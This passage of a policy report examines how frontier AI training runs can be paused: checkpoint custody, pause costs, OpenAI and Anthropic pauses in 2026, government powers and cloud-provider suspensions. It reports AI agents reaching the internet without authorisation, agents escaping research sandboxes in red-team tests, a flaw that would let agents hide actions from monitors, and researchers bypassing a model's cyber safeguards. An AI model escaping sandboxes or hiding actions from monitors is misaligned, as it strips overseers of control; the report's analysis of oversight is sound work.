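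The checkpoint that makes a suspension reversible is also what someone would need to use or steal the model. Deleting it would remove that risk but destroy months of work, which is hard to justify on a modest suspicion. The alternative is to keep the checkpoint and lock it, as OpenAI did with an internal research prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident. According to a July update to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted it from research access.

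A lock works only if it covers every copy of the model, including backups, older checkpoints and compressed versions sent to evaluators. A developer with the only key can unlock the model whenever it likes, so a government could require two keys and give one to a court or an inspectorate. That would stop the developer from secretly using the encrypted copy, but it wouldn't affect copies made before the lock.

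Theft is another reason to improve custody during a pause, because someone who steals the model's weights could ignore the pause order. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

### What a pause costs

At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8m to $7.2m a day. A two-week pause would therefore cost $67m to $101m, and a six-week pause $202m to $302m. Turning the chips off would save only about $134,000 of electricity a day, assuming 700 watts per chip and $80 per megawatt-hour, and not counting cooling. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but it loses the use of expensive machines as they age.

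Contracts can make the pause more expensive. A tenant that has reserved capacity for a year will often owe the full price whether or not it uses the chips, and it may have promised customers a new model by a certain date. Salaries add less to the cost. Five hundred specialists paid $1m a year each would together cost about $1.4m a day, and they seldom sit idle, because somebody has to fix the problem. In a security drive that began in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

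The biggest drawback of a pause is probably delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause can also delay a product for much longer than the pause itself lasts. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after its September halt and released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. But the pause may explain only part of that gap. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had dropped GPT-6.1 partly because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope.

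Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little.

OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The estimate of $67m to $101m for two weeks assumes that every chip sat idle, whereas OpenAI continued with other work. Meeting the conditions for resuming may cost more in the long run than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If half of a 100,000-chip cluster generates attempts for reinforcement learning, monitoring them would take the equivalent of 10,000 chips, or $600,000 a day at $2.50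 per chip-hour. After about 140 days, the total would exceed the cost of leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed training several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the company restarted training after the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the September halt.

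| Company and period | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Terms of restart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and network controls, wider monitoring, stricter alignment thresholds | OpenAI, OpenAI |
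| OpenAI, summer | Its largest frontier reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Escape tests, repairs, restricted internet access | The Tribune, 北京商报 |
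| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Unauthorised access by its models during evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automated monitor, manual review of some environments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, until January | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | WPXI |

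None of these was a general halt. In August OpenAI wrote in its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that the measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI also resumed work in stages. It restarted smaller runs under stricter controls after two weeks and the largest run on 28 August, and was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September.

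The September pause, which has ended, affected only internal work, so the public could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from some environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It expects to need more pauses, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

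Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for an updated monitor. The company had also briefly paused its own cyber evaluations and those run by outside partners. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests the pause in training environments was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in evaluations.

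Anthropic's restart conditions were perhaps strictest in an earlier episode. In April it froze all changes to the environments it used for production training for about a month, while staff rebuilt the system that runs them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. But Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for too long.

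### What outsiders could confirm

The public learned about these pauses late. OpenAI announced its September halt on the 25th, but it counts the pause as lasting 11 days, which puts the start on the 20th, the day of the incident, though Teknisk Ukeblad dates the decision to the 25th. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the 1 October restart on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would have thought training was still on hold.

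Anthropic's November delay is even harder to check, because the run had not begun and, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would now use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but this is better evidence that there was a delay than of exactly how long it was.

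Electricity readings could show that a data centre had gone idle, but they would be little help in confirming that a single run had paused. In 2026 both companies paused some work and continued with the rest, and a cluster that switches from a suspended run to serving customers may draw about as much power as before. Inspectors would need a register of chip use like the one Scher and Thiergart describe. A hash of the sealed checkpoint would help them recognise the file at restart, but it could not rule out that someone had continued training a copy elsewhere.

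Even a review by invited outsiders can leave a developer's fixes unverified. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The evidence that OpenAI was ready to resume therefore still came largely from OpenAI.

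The companies could also spot problems faster than any outside authority. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. A government relying on monthly reports might not learn of the same problem for weeks. Giving inspectors a live feed from the developer's monitors would shorten the delay, but a developer that wanted to hide a run could leave it out of the feed.

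OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop. Their staff knew which jobs used each model and where the copies were, and managers could order them to act. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But an unwilling developer could stop the run named in an order, then continue training from a copy of its checkpoint under another name. To prevent this, the order would have to cover every job that starts from the run's checkpoints, and whoever enforced it would need enough access to find those jobs.

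## What can governments order stopped today?

No government appears to have a law specifically for stopping a training run in progress. Existing powers cover related activities, such as selling the finished model, exporting chips and technology, dealing with foreigners, or building the next data centre. Some of these powers can take effect within hours. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in a single evening, but the company could continue training others.

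| Power | What it attaches to | Trigger | Speed | Penalty | Appeal | Could it halt a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Probably weeks to months | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | EU Court of Justice | Not directly |
| US export-control letter | Exports of chips, software and technology, including release to foreigners | Officials see an unacceptable risk of diversion | Hours | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches | Narrow, mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers | Only indirectly |
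| US emergency economic powers | Transactions and property with a foreign interest | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Hours to days | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches | Federal courts | Possibly, if a foreign developer uses an American supplier |
| California and New York frontier laws | Safety documents and incident reports | A missing or false document | Months or longer | Up to $1m per violation, or $3m for repeat violations in New York | State courts | No |
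| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | None | None | None | None needed | No |
| Construction and grid-approval halts | Future data centres | Local planning or power-supply concerns | Immediate for new projects | Refusal of a permit or connection | Usually the courts | No |

### Europe's powers over models on the market

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and gain access to a model to evaluate it under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials may start with a structured dialogue. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would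 recommend.

These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined under *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20bn would risk up to €600m, roughly the cost of renting 100,000 chips for the 116-day run in the earlier example ($696m at $2.50 per chip-hour). The fine is weakest against well-funded new laboratories with no sales, because they would risk only €15m, about three days' rent for the same cluster.

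Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that detailed rules for these proceedings took effect on 10 August 2026. The consultation draft gave providers at least 14 days to reply in writing, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. It also included a faster procedure for urgent cases, which let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on initial evidence of a breach. Providers can challenge any Commission decision under the Act before the Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the Court orders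 it.

Probably none of this applies to a training run. According to European Commission guidance, the rules bind providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission might therefore have nothing to recall if a company trained a model and used it only for its own research.

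The Commission may at least hear about a run early. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the provider can learn this before training ends. Officials could then ask about the developer's safeguards. If they disliked the answers and the developer kept training, their main threat would be to exclude the finished model from Europe, a threat that matters only to a developer that wants to sell it there.

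### American export controls and emergency powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security can act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for the exports it names. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this avoids the delay of making a public rule. In April 2025 the bureau used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. According to National Law Review, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors, and the company took a $5.5bn charge. The government reversed its position in July, again without a public document.

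A letter about chips affects future shipments but does little to stop a training run whose chips are already installed. However, the bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access extends its control to some rented computing power.

In January 2025, the government also issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, including models trained abroad in facilities built around American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but National Law Review found it still in the regulations in July 2026. Enforcing the rule would restrict where a developer could send the weights, but would not stop the developer from producing them.

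The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president separate emergency powers over foreign transactions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. A president could probably use the same law to forbid American cloud providers from serving a named foreign developer, which would stop any run it has on their chips. The law is much less suited to a domestic run, because it requires a threat from abroad and a transaction or property in which a foreigner has an interest. It also bars controls on "informational materials", and at least one litigant has argued that this exception protects AI models.

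### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

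The administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or pull the model.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

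An order about foreigners also shut out Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A user's internet address gives a rough location but doesn't show citizenship, and the order applied equally to a user in Moscow, a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build identity checks, and misclassifying even one user could have put it in breach.

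A narrower order might have avoided most of the disruption. One regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. If Commerce had restricted access only from those countries, Anthropic could have blocked connections by location. Some users would have disguised their location, but most customers would have kept the service.

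On 26 June, two weeks after its first letter, Commerce sent a second that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second letter did not cover Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

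Fable came back with a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back.

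### What the government kept private

Nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The public could read the first letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. A bipartisan group of House members demanded an explanation on 18 June. The government had still not given an official one by then, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post.

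Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because this type of letter does not require such a review.

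Anthropic describes the evidence very differently. It says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the findings of the government's own testers give little support to the claim that the original safeguards were dangerously weak. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell who was right without the government's assessment.

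Many critics accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but objected to how it had done so. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the government's fastest and least accountable tool, and noted that the White House had chosen a voluntary review system ten days earlier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, that action against one model would not help because the problem was the general growth of AI capabilities.

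Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, was more sympathetic. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, he credited the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation, but called its methods reactive and fairly chaotic. He also complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make them.

The order probably made other developers more cooperative. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and called the limit a short-term step. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. This is some support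 for Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that holding a severe sanction in reserve makes persuasion easier, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree.

### How well the suspension worked

The June order was a fast, easily reversed suspension. Customers lost access within hours and regained it in less than three weeks, and Anthropic kept the weights throughout. But the order was very imprecise, since a rule meant for foreigners cut off every American customer. Its secrecy also made it hard for other developers to learn what to do differently. McGuire noted that the government's standards for evaluating models were apparently classified.

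The order would have done little to stop an unsanctioned run, because it restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic trained the new classifier while the controls were in force and launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted them. A similar letter could hinder a run by barring foreign researchers from the model they were training, but the developer could give their work to American colleagues while the chips kept running. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign staff might also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

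### Whether remote access is an export

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied partly on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It also treated access to the models as a release of technology. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

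However, a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud providers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

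The government could reply that access may transfer some of the technology, because users can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument would justify restricting dangerous answers more easily than banning all foreign use. He considers the government's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls its position a considerable stretch.

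The courts had little time to settle the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Even an urgent case can take longer than the June suspension lasted. On 27 February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked parts of that action 27 days later.

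Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so the episode did not show how the government would have responded to a refusal. A developer that expected to win in court might have kept its models online.

### State laws, voluntary promises and pending bills

American state laws are more transparent but much weaker. California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1m per violation, enough to rent 100,000 chips for about four hours. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and generally requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier law. None of the three appears to let officials order a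 run to stop, but a report under one of these laws could alert a federal agency that has stronger powers.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no enforcement clause. The six companies that signed it agreed that each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official's article in Homeland Security News Wire, compares the accord with agreements that by law must be verifiable and enforceable, those negotiated by the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. A company that falsely claimed in public to have carried out an audit might be liable for deception, but one that continued a dangerous run would break no duty under the accord.

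The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would come closer to giving the government power to suspend AI systems. Lieu's office quotes a supporter who argues that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500m a year from a model whose training used more than $100m of computing power. These companies would need to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. Companies that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20m a day.

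That penalty is more than three times the daily rent for 100,000 chips. It accumulates for as long as the developer refuses, and would reach $2.3bn over a 116-day run. But the bill would probably apply too late to prevent a dangerous model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control over a system, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100m in damage. A quiet run that had harmed nobody would not meet them, and the bill would not cover a start-up without the required revenue. Congress does not appear to have passed it by December 2026. If it does not pass before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as will those of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

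### Construction and grid approval

Public authorities can also halt data-centre construction or the approval of new grid connections, as they recently have in Texas and Finland. These measures limit future computing power but do not affect a site that already has its buildings, chips and electricity. A 116-day training run on existing chips would finish long before a blocked data centre could have opened.

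A halt matters more to a developer whose next run needs a larger cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, and few existing buildings have that much spare power. The developer could still try to build in another state or country, or generate electricity on site. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, so a shortage of new capacity might not shrink its largest run.

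Such halts are also imprecise, because a planning office or grid operator reviewing a request for land or power usually cannot tell whether the site will train a frontier model or store hospital records. Officials can lift a halt at any time, but the projects it delayed may take months or years to catch up. Cutting power to a data centre that is already running requires separate legal authority and equipment.

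## What can a cloud provider cut off, and what stays out of its reach?

A cloud provider can stop a customer's training run without waiting for a new law. Its contract usually lets it suspend anyone who breaks the terms of service, and its staff can do so remotely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off an account as highly feasible, because providers control their hardware both physically and through software. The paper considers it currently impossible to cut off a single model unless the provider can look at the customer's code or data. How precisely a provider can act depends on what it rents out.

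### Three ways to rent computing power

Many customers rent virtual machines. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several of these, each of which acts as a separate computer with its own operating system. The provider runs the hypervisor, so it can count, pause or delete each virtual machine. Customers with very large AI jobs usually have whole servers to themselves, but the provider's software may still run underneath theirs.

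Other customers rent "bare metal", which means whole servers without the provider's software. They install everything themselves, so the provider can see little of what happens inside the machines. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network. If it disconnects the servers from one another, a large run stops almost immediately because the chips can't exchange their corrections to the weights.

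In the third arrangement, the tenant owns the chips and leases only the building. The landlord supplies space, electricity, cooling and guards.

| | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Leased building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | The customer's | The customer's | The tenant's, but not those of the tenant's own customers |
| Chip-hours | Exact, for each virtual machine | Hours rented, with less detail on actual use | None, unless the tenant reports them |
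| Power use | Each server | Each server or rack | Each rack or the whole hall |
| Network traffic | Volume and pattern | Volume and pattern | Only on lines the landlord supplies |
| Code, data and weights | Normally hidden | Normally hidden | Hidden |
| Smallest unit it can stop | One virtual machine | One server or its network connection | One rack's power supply |
| Data it can freeze | Everything in its storage service | The same, plus the servers' own disks if it takes the servers back | None |

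A cloud provider can estimate from billing records alone how much computation a customer could have done, a calculation Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days has bought at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 10^25 at the 40% efficiency common in training. The provider therefore knows that this customer could just have reached the EU's threshold, but not whether it trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or answered users' questions. Customers can hardly falsify the calculation, because it uses the same figures as their bills.

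A provider can learn more about what the chips are doing from patterns of use. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy, moves data between servers in a regular rhythm and sends little to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies often already collect such data to improve their services. In one line of research, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognise, because it mixes training with inference. An error rate of 5% is too high for an automatic cut-off, though it may be acceptable for deciding which customers to question.

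### A suspension, step by step

If a provider suspects that a tenant with 10,000 rented chips is carrying out an unsanctioned run, it can start with a warning that asks the tenant to explain the work. This takes almost no effort, but it gives a dishonest tenant time to copy its checkpoints elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the provider can block large outgoing transfers before it sends the warning, but this also interrupts lawful backups.

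The provider can then freeze new capacity by lowering the tenant's quota. The tenant can't add machines or renew a reservation, but its current run continues. A freeze matters mainly to a tenant that is still expanding or whose reservation is about to end.

A provider can stop a training run by withdrawing the tenant's accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training. It can leave the tenant's ordinary servers and files alone, so people who use the tenant's website may notice nothing. Providers are practised at this because they sell spare capacity cheaply on condition that they can take it back, often with 30 seconds to two minutes of notice. Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint at 100 gigabytes a second takes slightly more than two minutes, so a careful provider would allow perhaps ten, at a cost of about $4,000 in chip time. Someone must also copy any data on the accelerator servers'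 own disks, since providers normally erase these before the next customer arrives.

Locking the account is much broader. Nobody at the tenant can log in, and its programs lose permission to read files or start machines. Everything the tenant runs with that provider may stop, including its email and payroll. A lock makes sense if the provider expects the tenant to restart the run under another project, or if the law forbids serving the tenant at all. It is excessive if the only concern is one job on one cluster.

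Providers must decide separately what to do with stored files. They often delete a closed account's files after some weeks or months, so an investigator needs a hold to prevent deletion. The hold can also prevent changes, but the provider must still decide whether the customer may read and copy the files.

A provider can restore a login in minutes, but restoring a cluster takes much longer if another customer has taken the chips. Keeping 10,000 chips idle for the suspended tenant costs $600,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. A contract or statute would have to settle in advance who pays if the suspicion proves wrong.

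### Other customers, and custody of the data

A suspension seldom harms the provider's other customers directly, because virtual machines are separate from one another and frontier-scale tenants rarely share servers. It does harm the suspended customer's own clients. Locking the account of a company that resells computing power could shut down hundreds of businesses that know nothing about the run. In a leased building, cutting power to a shared hall stops every tenant in it.

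Stored data creates a conflict between the customer and the investigators. A checkpoint is evidence of the run and also the customer's property, perhaps worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Letting the customer download it allows training to continue elsewhere, but withholding it locks an innocent company out of its own work if the suspicion was mistaken. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, generally gives customers who switch cloud providers at least 30 days to retrieve their data, so an order to withhold checkpoints there would probably need an explicit exception.

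As a compromise, the provider could seal a copy of everything relevant and let the customer retrieve its ordinary business records. Storing a sealed 14-terabyte checkpoint costs only about $280 a month at $20 per terabyte. Sorting the files is harder, because a provider that can't read them can't reliably tell a payroll archive from a set of weights. An independent examiner could sort them, but might need the customer's encryption keys.

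A cut-off may also affect evidence in an unrelated court case. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions on Israeli security agencies have complicated the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The account comes from a community news site and deserves some caution, but the problem is plausible, because a court may need to establish where a recording came from, and the system that held it may no longer be accessible.

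### Making providers check their customers

Cloud providers can already suspend customers, and several proposals would require them to identify their customers and, in some cases, cut them off. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow from the laws that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. They argue that cloud access gives a government finer control than chip sales do, because a provider can limit or shut off rented computing power at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

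Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. A customer approaching a threshold, initially about the scale of GPT-4, would have to go through checks before crossing it. The provider would establish who owns and directs the company, what the computing power is for and whether the customer sublets any of it. It would also look for signs that the customer was using the computing power for something other than the stated purpose. It would report high-risk customers to the government and refuse those on official blacklists. The threshold would have affected very few customers at the time, because GPT-4 cost $50m to train, according to an estimate Egan and Heim cite.

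Banking history suggests that such a duty needs penalties behind it. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, and some split large transactions to stay below the reporting limit.

AI developers could also divide a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the computation used for the largest existing models. A next-generation model typically needs about ten times as much computation, so its developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid detection by all of them. A lower threshold makes splitting harder. To keep each share of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run below 10^24, a developer would need more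 than five hundred providers. But 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.7m in chip rental, so the checks would also cover many more ordinary customers. With either threshold, providers would have to compare records to detect a split run, and Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information.

The US government adopted part of the idea in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized them before the order was revoked a year later. Ansari counts the order as proof that reporting by cloud providers is workable, but that seems too strong, because providers never had to operate the scheme in full. The November 2026 export rule restores some of the pressure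 to identify customers, because an operator can hardly comply without finding out where its customers are headquartered.

Heim and colleagues propose a larger role for cloud providers as intermediaries between developers and regulators. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and restrict customers that break the rules. In 2024, they found no explicit US legal authority requiring a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model it might misuse later, and the powers they examined did not cover risks from models developed in the United States. No government appears to have created the full role since. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises the objections that openly available models can run outside the large clouds and that monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy. Both objections apply more to inference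 than to frontier training, which still needs large clusters and involves few customers.

California came closest to legally requiring cluster operators to be able to shut customers down. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s in the number format used earlier. Operators would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100m, ask about the customer's purpose and keep records for seven years. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources such a customer was using to train or run models.

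The bill required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown, but it did not say when they had to do so. An official who wanted to stop a particular run would probably have had to go to court. Fines for cluster operators started at up to $50,000 and were capped at $10m for related violations. Even the $10m cap is less than two days' rent for 100,000 chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The frontier law that California passed a year later left out the duties on cluster operators. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress would also require an off switch, but it would place the duty on AI developers.

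### Two suspensions by Microsoft

Microsoft cut off two prominent customers in 2025. Neither was training a frontier model, but the cases show how a provider makes such decisions and how customers react.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They found that Azure data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland held more than 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store "a million calls an hour"*. Microsoft began a review. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* reports that the company found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and, on 25 September, disabled a set of cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's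 defence ministry.

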